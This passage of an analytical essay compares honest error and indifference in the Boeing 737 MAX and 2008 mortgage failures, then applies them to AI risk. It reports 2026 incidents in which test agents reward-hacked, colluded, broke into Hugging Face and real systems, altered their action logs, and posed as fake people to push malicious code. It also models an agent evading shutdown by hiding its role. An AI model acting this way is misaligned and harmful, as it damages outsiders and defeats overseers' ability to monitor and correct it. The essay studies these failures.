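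A limit on production probably mattered more to Boeing. After the accident the FAA capped 737 output at 38 aircraft a month and kept the cap until October 2025. Each delayed delivery held up a payment many times larger than the fine. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told a hearing in April 2025 that the company wouldn't raise output unless its performance showed "a stable production system", according to Fortune (2025). He had little choice, but the cap gave Boeing's managers a commercial reason to measure and improve quality.

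### Boeing's authority in 2026

View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* explains that after the crashes, the FAA took back only the last step of the work it had delegated to Boeing, certifying that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, which had production defects, in 2022. FAA officials tried to return this step to Boeing in August 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and that they based their case for the 787 on three inspections.

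The FAA's second attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). If Boeing's representatives had been ignoring faults, we would expect them to have recorded fewer than the FAA's inspectors. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that the two groups had "comparable production quality findings", and it let Boeing issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. In May 2025, before the alternating weeks began, the FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years.

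This is better evidence than interviews, but Boeing's representatives knew their results would affect the decision. The comparison also covers only production. Inspectors at this stage check that an aircraft matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a perfect inspector would have passed the aircraft that crashed.

Outsiders still have doubts about the rest of the system. The NTSB thought that Boeing and the FAA had improved their training and processes since 2024 but needed to identify manufacturing risks better, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025). The inspector general is also examining how the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, as airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

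### Keeping 5 percent of the risk

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, required firms that package loans into securities to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. They can hold 5 percent of every tranche, and so bear 5 percent of any loss, or hold a first-loss slice worth 5 percent of the deal, which absorbs all losses until it is wiped out.

The banker in the earlier example earns $2,000 for making a $190,000 loan to a borrower he knows has invented his income. Such loans lose an average of $12,000 each if house prices fall, and nothing if they rise.

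| What the banker keeps | His loss per loan if prices fall | Expected loss if he thinks a fall is 5 percent likely | Expected loss if he thinks it is 50 percent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of every tranche | $600 | $30 | $300 |
| The first losses, up to 5 percent of the pool | $9,500 | $475 | $4,750 |

If the lender had to keep a twentieth of every tranche, he would make the loan even if he were certain that prices would fall. If he had to keep the first losses instead, he would stop lending once he thought the chance of a fall was above 21 percent. Most mortgage analysts before 2008 thought it was far lower, so even this stricter rule would probably not have stopped a lender who agreed with them.

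The rule also has wide exemptions. Regulators exempted safer home loans, then in 2014 defined that category broadly and dropped a proposal to require a 20 percent down payment. Loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are effectively exempt. In 2018 a federal appeals court exempted most managers of collateralized loan obligations, which are pools of company loans, because they buy the loans on the open market.

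Commercial property loans provide a better test, because the rule covers many of them. In *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (2020), the economist Craig Furfine found that after the rule took effect, borrowers took out smaller loans relative to the value of their property and had more income to cover the payments. The rule seems to have made these loans safer, but borrowers also paid markedly higher interest rates.

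### Telling buyers what sellers know

American regulators also required sellers of publicly offered mortgage securities to publish data on each underlying loan. The rule has had limited reach because sellers can avoid it by selling privately to large investors.

The European Central Bank had more leverage. From January 2013, banks that wanted to borrow from it against these securities had to report standard data on every loan behind them. Aytekin Ertan, Maria Loumioti and Regina Wittenberg-Moerman found in *Enhancing Loan Quality Through Transparency* (2017) that loans made after the change defaulted less often, and that banks lost less money on the ones that did default.

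Banks already had most of this information about their borrowers, so better internal risk estimates probably weren't the main cause of the improvement. Disclosure let outsiders see which banks had lent carelessly, which made careless lending less profitable. A reform that seems to add information can therefore work by changing the incentives of people who already had it.

### Who chooses the certifier

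The boldest proposal would have stopped sellers from choosing their own rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign an agency to each new structured security. House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a study. The Securities and Exchange Commission published the study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never adopted the proposal.

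Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed business would have less reason to be accurate, and that investors might think the government had endorsed the ratings. The first objection is serious if a board assigns work at random, but it could instead give more work to agencies with better records. The second is harder to answer, because too much trust in ratings was part of the original problem.

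Nobody has tested this reform on American mortgage ratings, but Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. They later added bonuses for accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reported that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and that the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors.

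Concern about ratings has since moved to private credit, loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Insurers need less capital to back highly rated loans, so the borrower and the insurer can gain from a generous rating. Many of these ratings are private, so outsiders can't easily check them. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of American state regulators, found that private ratings averaged more than two notches above their own assessments. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-minus.) The gap may partly reflect information that the agencies had and the staff lacked. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, a bank that competes with private lenders, compared the situation to the shopping for ratings before 2008.

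### Whether managers weigh the penalty

Vaughan argued in 1998 that punishment relies on a calculation that managers rarely make. She cited Grabosky's review of misconduct by public bodies and several direct tests of deterrence. Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper found only weak evidence that punishing companies stopped them from reoffending. David Weisburd and colleagues followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found that prison had no detectable effect on whether they reoffended. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found no support for deterrence among managers. Some studies found that a threatening regulator got less compliance.

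However, when Raymond Paternoster and Simpson asked people how they would act in invented business situations, the threat of punishment mattered in some of them. Vaughan objected that such studies tell people that an act is illegal and what they could gain or lose by it, which rarely happens at work.

Vaughan's explanation comes from the normalization of deviance. A manager who thinks he is following normal practice doesn't expect to be penalised for it. If the company fires him, his successor faces the same deadlines. A fine can make matters worse by taking money from an organisation that was already cutting corners to reduce its spending. Vaughan accepted that punishment has other purposes, such as holding people accountable, but she wanted regulators to visit more often and to make top managers match their goals to their resources.

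Vaughan's evidence counts more against occasional punishment than against incentives in general. Weisburd's study covers people who had already offended despite the threat of prison, so it can't show how many others the threat deterred. Incentives can also affect people who never calculate what they stand to gain or lose. Pay changed how carefully the Indian loan officers screened applications, and a bonus can bias an engineer's judgment without the engineer noticing. Her own proposal to reduce production pressure is an incentive reform of this kind.

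Later studies have found clearer effects. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). They found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because managers at other mills came to believe they were more likely to be punished.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4 percent at randomly inspected workplaces in California compared with similar ones. Inspectors point out hazards and can also impose fines, so the result doesn't show which of these reduced injuries. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of corporate offending and found little effect from punishment alone and a more consistent effect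 from combining several approaches.

### What a successful reform reveals

In practice, the result of a reform is weak evidence of what caused a disaster. In theory, if better information makes an industry safer, its people had probably been mistaken, and if only higher penalties work, they had probably been indifferent.

Suppose error and indifference are equally likely causes of a disaster, and that a reform that only adds information would work 70 percent of the time if the cause was error and 30 percent of the time if it was indifference. If the reform works, the probability that error was the cause rises from 50 to 70 percent. A package that also changes incentives might work 75 percent of the time if the cause was error and 65 percent of the time if it was indifference. If that package works, the probability that error was the cause rises only to 54 percent.

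Even when a reform changes only incentives, its success can have several explanations. If a firm becomes safer after its managers' bonuses change, the managers may have been indifferent to safety before. Or they may have been motivated reasoners whose estimates became more accurate once they had less to gain from optimism. The firm may also have started paying for better research.

A reform's failure is just as ambiguous, because many reforms barely take effect. Boeing's representatives still feared for their pay after the 2020 act, and the rule on keeping 5 percent of the risk doesn't apply to most American home loans. If either reform fails to prevent another disaster, that won't show that incentives were unimportant.

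Disasters are also rare, so it takes a long time to see whether a reform has worked. Suppose a reform cuts the rate of major accidents from one every ten years to one every twenty. The chance of five years without an accident rises only from 61 to 78 percent, so five years without one would be weak evidence that the reform worked.

The effect of a change is easier to identify when nothing else changes at the same time. S&P's switch to charging bond issuers was informative because only the customer changed. But after two fatal crashes, Congress could hardly have delayed some of its remedies to measure the effect of the others.

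## Whether more capable AI would avoid these outcomes

After the 737 MAX crashes and the 2008 financial crisis, reformers tried to change both what decision-makers knew and what they stood to lose. A popular argument about AI implies that knowledge alone would be enough, because a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would also be competent enough to foresee it and avoid causing it by accident.

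In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives a well-known version of the argument that more capable AI would avoid these outcomes. He discusses stories in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips. These stories, he argues, assume an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements, "yet so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc" through simple misunderstandings. They also assume designers who are brilliant but give the AI control of the universe without testing it.

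### What each explanation does to the argument

If experts mostly cause disasters through honest error, Pinker has a strong case. The bank analysts who put the chance of a long fall in house prices at 5 percent needed a better forecast, and a system that reasoned better than they did about everything else could probably have made one.

If indifference is the main cause, better forecasts would help much less. Investment banks bought loans even though they already knew that many of them were substandard.

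Motivated reasoning and strategic ignorance fall between honest error and incentive-driven indifference. A more capable system should make fewer plain mistakes, but people who reason well can still convince themselves of a convenient answer, and a forecast doesn't help someone who avoids asking for it.

Pinker's dam example confuses error with indifference. He writes that the AI might flood the town, "not caring about the people who drowned", and then treats the flood as a misunderstanding. But a system can know that people live below the dam and give their deaths no weight. Pinker would reply that such a system has misunderstood its operators, because interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence. That is a good reason to expect a capable system to know what its operators want. However, Pinker himself writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and whether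 the system acts on that knowledge depends on its aims.

His argument works better against a different worry. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, describes a misaligned system that harms people because it doesn't properly understand the context of its task. This is honest error, which should become rarer as systems improve. Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety advocate, is instead worried about what AI systems will aim for. He told The Star in *When AI goes rogue* (2026), "We haven't yet figured out how to make AI care about humanity."

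### The stopping threshold

In the earlier model, an actor goes ahead when B > s × p̂ × L. Rearranging this gives the belief at which it stops:

p̂ = B / (s × L)

For an AI system, s is the weight it gives other people's losses when it chooses an action, and it can do this without having feelings. The table uses the earlier numbers, a gain of 50 and a possible loss of 10,000, and assumes that every actor correctly forecasts the probability of the loss as 0.01.

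| Share of the loss that counts, s | Belief at which the actor stops | Decision with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | stops |
| 0.6 | 0.008 | stops |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | proceeds |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | proceeds |
| 0.004 | none, since it would have to exceed 1 | proceeds |

A perfect forecast stops only actors that count at least half of the loss. The actor in the last row would go ahead even if disaster were certain, so competence protects people only from losses that the actor counts.

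Better forecasting can even cause a disaster. Suppose the actor with s = 0.2 wrongly believes the probability is 0.03. It calculates its own expected loss as 60 and stops. When it learns that the true probability is 0.01, it revises that loss to 20 and goes ahead, although the total expected loss is still twice the gain.

A capable agent can also make its projects safer, which counts in favor of the competence argument, but safeguards usually cost something. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and lowers the probability of disaster from 0.01 to 0.002, which prevents an expected loss of 80. An actor that counts the whole loss pays for the safeguard and can then justify going ahead with the project. An actor that counts only a fifth of it values the safeguard at 16, less than it costs, and so goes ahead without it.

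These results come from the model, not from the literature on AI risk, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes something close to a low s. It says an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity. A dangerously misaligned AI would show "catastrophic underweighting", treating some ways of disempowering humans as much less bad than it should. The paper then asks what reason there is to expect developers to build and deploy agents that badly misaligned.

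The model gives some support to that scepticism, because serious harm requires a large gap between the loss the agent counts and the loss people suffer. An agent with s = 0.9, for example, goes wrong only when the gain is more than 90 percent of the expected loss, and then the harm exceeds the gain by very little.

### An AI that advises managers

An AI adviser would give managers better forecasts without changing their incentives. The FAA already had a forecast of more fatal crashes when it let the 737 MAX keep flying. A more accurate forecast might have persuaded officials who were relying on the short-term risk being low, but it wouldn't have made grounding the aircraft cheaper for Boeing.

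The AI researcher Katja Grace (2020) questions the usual division of AI disasters into misuse, misalignment and accident. She thinks a likely route to bad outcomes is AI that gets a group of people what they want at the expense of resources they don't own or care about. Leaded gasoline followed this pattern without AI. Drivers got cheap fuel that didn't knock, while children who had no cars or shares in Ethyl absorbed the lead.

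Managers could also keep asking an AI until they got the forecast they wanted. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that language models can answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. A manager who hoped to launch on time could reword her question several times and sincerely believe she was improving it. This is a guess about how managers would behave, but it fits Kunda's account of how people build a case for the conclusion they want.

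On the other hand, good forecasts would make it harder for managers to deny that they knew about a risk. If courts treated an AI's forecast like an engineer's report, a manager who read it and went ahead would look reckless instead of negligent. Cheap forecasts would also stop firms from using the cost of a study as their usual excuse for not investigating, though firms could still have a reason not to ask for a forecast if the law penalised them for knowing about a risk.

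### An AI that acts on its own aims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes failures of competence from failures of aims. An AI that misjudges a share price while trying to make money on the stock market, as its designers wanted, has failed in competence. He calls an AI misaligned only if its unintended behaviour is competent and comes from a problem with its objectives. He compares a misaligned AI to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

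Greater competence should prevent bad presentations, but it would also make an AI more effective at theft. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms. This AI could cause the blackout in town B even if it predicted that blackout perfectly.

Carlsmith doesn't think this kind of harm threatens humanity's future. If the grid AI doesn't try to gain power or resist correction, he finds it hard to see why people wouldn't notice the problem and contain it. He worries mainly about agents that seek power because it would help them achieve almost any aim. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such agents by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

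The history of leaded gasoline weakens his reassurance about lesser disasters. Lead can't resist removal, but it stayed in American gasoline for more than seventy years, partly because the companies that profited from it paid for most of the research on it. Companies that profited from an AI system could defend it in the same way while it slowly did harm.

An indifferent agent would still have selfish reasons to avoid some disasters, since operators might shut it down or the disaster might destroy something it needed. Suppose that an agent gives no weight to other people and would lose 10,000 units of value, by its own standards, if it were shut down. It can gain 50 units from an action that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster would lead to shutdown 80 percent of the time, the agent's expected loss is 80 units, so it doesn't act. If it could reduce the chance of shutdown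 to 30 percent by hiding its part in the disaster or resisting being switched off, the expected loss would be 30 units and it would go ahead. Greater capability would help the agent foresee a shutdown and might also help it escape one.

This agent is a version of the amoral calculator. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, describes an AI whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue, with no regard for ethics beyond "laws that are still too expensive to break".

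People disagree about whether AI agents would resist being shut down. Pinker thinks humans seek dominance because natural selection shaped them that way, so machines neednn't do the same. Carlsmith replies that power is useful whatever an agent's history. He observes that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also accepts that training might steer AI systems away from plans to gain power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that they would seek power, but thinks it may be of little use for predicting what they do.

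### Training in place of pay

Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others. Although an AI has no salary or career to protect, those rewards could have an effect similar to the pressures on a Boeing engineer or a rating analyst. If a developer rewarded a system for finishing projects and seldom penalised it for harm that appeared years later, the system might learn to rate projects as safe.

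Training helps to form an AI system's aims, whereas a bonus tempts someone who already has other aims. In that respect, training is more like hiring than pay. Mortgage firms may have preferred to employ optimists, who didn't need a bonus to believe that house prices would rise. All this is an inference from research on people and doesn't show that AI systems develop such biases.

In a personal essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes how he thinks current systems go wrong. A model might follow the letter of an instruction but not its spirit, or prioritize finishing a task so strongly that it ignores constraints its user would obviously want. He calls this "bounded misalignment". He sees little sign that models pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, but warns that bounded misalignment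 could still be extremely harmful where the stakes are high.

Barak also considers what happens if AI systems help to build their successors. He doubts that misalignment would stay exactly constant from one generation to the next. Over 20 generations, it would end up about 2.7 times as large if it grew by 5 percent each time, and about 36 percent of it would remain if it shrank by 5 percent each time. Barak thinks developers can make it shrink with enough investment and care. If he is right, more capable AI could well be safer, but only because people had worked on its aims as well as its forecasts.

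### An AI that certifies

Boeing's authorized representatives knew about problems with the MAX because they worked for Boeing, which also made it harder for them to tell the FAA. An AI certifier might avoid this trade-off. Barak points out that overseers could let an AI monitor read secret files and then erase its memory, and that nobody could hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. He was writing about oversight of governments, but such a system could have read Boeing's emails about MCAS before the crashes rather than after.

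He also argues that AI systems can monitor one another as long as they don't collude, so adding monitors raises the chance that one will catch a failure. Extra monitors would help less if a company used ten copies of the same model, because they could all miss the same fault without colluding.

It also matters who sets the limit on acceptable risk. Suppose that an AI certifier estimates the risk of every design perfectly, that holding back a design costs the manufacturer $2 million, and that a disaster would cost $1 billion in total. Someone who counted the whole loss would set the certifier to reject any design with at least a 0.2 percent chance of disaster. A manufacturer that bore a fifth of the loss would set the limit at 1 percent, so a design with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster would pass. The manufacturer could get this result by choosing the certifier's settings, without distorting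 its estimates, much as banks could choose among rating agencies.

### Where honest error returns

Pinker also argues that no machine will be all-knowing, because a system has to learn one domain at a time by testing its explanations against reality. He is probably right, but this weakens his claim that a powerful AI would foresee its own accidents. People will want capable systems to do things nobody has done before, and there will be little evidence to test their explanations against. NASA's engineers couldn't reproduce all the forces of a shuttle flight on the ground, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't have given them the missing data.

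A more capable system can also make more serious mistakes in total if people use it more. Suppose a new system misjudges one serious hazard in 1,000, while the old one misjudged one in 100. If people trust the new system with 20 times as many decisions about such hazards, it will make twice as many serious mistakes. Mitchell observes that language models' "unhumanlike failures" haven't disappeared as the models have improved, so some of those mistakes may be hard to anticipate.

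It may be hard to tell honest errors from harm caused by indifference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as harm that people or AI systems cause without realising the consequences, and misalignment as an AI knowingly acting against its developer's intent. Its example of an accident is the *Challenger* disaster, which it attributes to a missing O-ring seal. But the seal was there, and engineers had been measuring damage to such seals for years. Neither definition covers an AI that knowingly harms outsiders while doing what its developer wants.

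### The companies that build AI

Pinker trusts AI's designers because of the record of safety engineering. He writes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This is real evidence, but the method works only if people can recognise and survive the accidents. Lead from car exhausts produced no useful accident statistics for decades, and a disaster caused by a very powerful AI might be too large to learn from.

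Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, respond to a related hope in If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. They argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete, and cite Boeing and Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Both companies are still giants.

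Volkswagen is a better example than Boeing, because cheating on a test is deliberate. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Boeing's management knew about the flaws in MCAS and downplayed them, but the company's internal records don't fully support that claim. Two successful companies are also too few to show that recklessness usually benefits a company. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns took huge risks and collapsed, but only after helping to cause a crisis.

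Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also warn that competitive pressure may make developers less cautious, and so more likely to lose control of an AI. Carlsmith's category of unintended behaviour even includes cases where designers think their system is likely to seek power against their wishes and deploy it anyway. He admits that this classification isn't particularly principled. The category groups developers who misjudge a risk with those who judge it correctly and go ahead.

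Yudkowsky and Soares write that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI will cause a civilisation-level catastrophe. A developer who holds that view can't claim to have overlooked the danger, but may still care about it. The decision to continue depends on how much the developer's own participation changes the risk. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if it keeps building AI and 21 percent if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. It could care about the whole loss and still keep building.

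That belief would also be convenient for any company that wanted to stay in the race, so it could easily be motivated reasoning. One warning sign would be if the company judged its rivals to be more dangerous whenever competing with them became more profitable.

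## Whether AI agents that cause harm recognise it

Arguments about future AI can now be compared with what existing AI agents have done. An agent is an AI model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs, as well as write text. In 2026 several agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Investigators could read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Researchers studying Boeing and the mortgage banks had to infer people's beliefs from emails and house sales. A chain of thought is closer to a direct record of reasoning, though it may be incomplete or misleading.

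Saying that an agent recognised an act as out of bounds means only that it registered this in its reasoning, not that it felt anything about it.

### Models that disowned their own cheating

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, noticed that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores on its tasks. The models had exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the setup instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models showed that they understood what users wanted and disavowed cheating when asked about it. It therefore rejects the innocent explanation that they thought a high score was all the user wanted.

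An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that a model made the same judgment while it was cheating. A person asked "Was that what I wanted?" may also see the problem only then. Telling the model beforehand what is wanted is more informative. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models cheated 80 percent of the time with a prompt's original wording, and 95 percent when the prompt told them to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be chance (with 20 attempts per wording, it would amount to three), but the instruction clearly didn't stop the cheating.

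Models can also learn to excuse what they do. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) rewarded models for pursuing certain goals, then gave them written rules that conflicted with those goals. As the models broke the rules more often, they increasingly misread the rules in their chains of thought or played down the harm. A sufficiently powerful model could spot these rationalisations in a smaller model's reasoning. Other attempts at detection were less accurate, so the researchers doubted whether any model could reliably spot them in today's most advanced systems.

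This looks a lot like human motivated reasoning, but the model's excuse might not have affected what it did. Kunda's volunteers had to persuade themselves before they could accept a convenient conclusion, whereas a model might have learned to break the rule and also to write an excuse for it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) therefore looks for motivated reasoning in a model's internal activity before and after the model writes its chain of thought.

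### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

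The agents' chains of thought are evidence against the suggestion, made by Fortune (2026) later that month, that the agents may not even have considered what they were doing to be cheating. These chains of thought are the main evidence in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack went too far but decided to continue because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it".

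Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept attacking in other ways. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be manipulative, so agents could apply an ethical rule when they considered it. METR scanned its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct and found between three and six, none of which did so.

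The agents did make one large factual mistake. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting a flag the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they could have passed just by submitting it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's figures are consistent with both motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records.

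The attack therefore resembles the case in the earlier model where the actor is partly mistaken and partly indifferent. If the agents had known how OpenAI scored the test, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would still have cheated, knowing that it was cheating.

An agent can also recognise that an act is forbidden without judging how much harm it will do. Many of the agents may have done this, since their reasoning was mostly about the scope of the task and seldom about how much the attack would harm Hugging Face. Perhaps the Boeing managers who delayed fixing the broken alert did the same.

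Selfishness describes the agents' motives poorly. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the scorer, and 21 of the 100 mentioned helping other agents. But an agent can be generous to its colleagues and still give almost no weight to outsiders' losses, as people in organisations often do.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, the agent successfully altered the record of its actions, though all the alterations were small. When agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. So the concealment shows that the agents expected the scorer to penalise them, but it doesn't show that they thought they were doing serious harm.

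METR's evidence also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and admitted that they would have struggled to tell if its analysis was misleading. Some findings about awareness came from samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its concern that developers might stop inviting outside investigators affected its drafting decisions. Ethyl's veto gave it more control over the Bureau of Mines than OpenAI had over METR. METR at least explained its arrangement to readers, and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's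 conclusions except where noted.

### Claude models that thought the targets were fictional

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each model had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular.

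The models therefore started with an honest error that their developer had caused. They then came across evidence that the targets were real. What each model did next helps distinguish honest error from indifference, as Boeing's conduct after the first crash does.

| Model | What its reasoning showed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real, and in two runs decided it must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
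| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Recognised that publishing its harmful software would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Published the software, which ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model, in one run | Concluded late in the run that the target was real | Stopped |

The internal model fits honest error best, although it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one of them before it stopped.

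Mythos 5 looks more like a motivated reasoner. It decided that the internet was fake partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections. It also treated the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. It never reconsidered, even when real computers began installing its software. But the prompt had told it that it was in a simulation, and even a reasoner with no stake in the answer would have needed strong evidence to abandon that belief. A useful test would be whether Mythos 5 also rejects the date when doing so doesn't help it finish a task.

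Opus 4.7's behaviour is the hardest to excuse. Anthropic writes that when the model continued, it did so because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge. But in its more detailed account, Anthropic describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model recognised that the system was real and continued without assuming it was part of the challenge.

The newest of the three models behaved best, which gives some support to the argument that more capable AI will avoid such outcomes. But Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The newest model may also have been trained differently in how to behave, so its restraint may not be due to greater capability.

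### Fake identities in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work. In late July, its agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of those attempts, they took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

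In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer rejected it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

If a person had covered their tracks like this, it would be good evidence that they knew they were doing wrong. It's weaker evidence here, because an agent that thought it was playing an attacker in a simulation would have done the same. AISI reported a "mixed picture" of how far the agent believed the test was fictional, and couldn't say when it had understood that its actions were real.

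AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so some agents wrongly believed they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had the instructions they needed, so this mistake can't be the whole explanation.

### Consistent failures and erratic ones

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches the question through statistics. It asks whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, or fail erratically in a way that looks more like an industrial accident. For repeated attempts at the same task, it splits the error into two parts:

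error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a system tends to make the same mistake every time, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose we score an attempt as 1 if an agent breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that breaks them in 90 percent of attempts has a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 10 percent. An agent that breaks them in 10 percent of attempts has a squared bias of 0.01 and still has a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90 percent.

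In the researchers' artificial environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger. If real agents follow the same pattern, the failures that remain in very capable systems will be hard to predict, and fewer of them will come from a fixed wrong goal.

The incidents of 2026 don't all fit one pattern. At AISI, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, which gives an error-incoherence of about 79 percent. At OpenAI, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages joined the attack on Hugging Face, which gives an error-incoherence of less than 10 percent. Both error-incoherence figures are rough, and OpenAI's agents influenced one another, so their attempts weren't independent.

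This measure doesn't show whether an agent recognised what it was doing, because occasional wrongdoing can be deliberate, as when a banker sometimes commits fraud. An agent that knowingly breaks the rules once in ten attempts would score as highly incoherent, as would one that misreads its instructions once in ten.

### How far to trust a chain of thought

A model may leave things out of its chain of thought or make them up. When the task is hard, the chain of thought is more likely to show what the model relied on. METR (2025) studied models that had received clues to a problem. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the text that it was using one. An attack lasting several days requires a lot of written reasoning, so much of the planning should be visible, but a quick judgment that something is forbidden need not appear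 at all.

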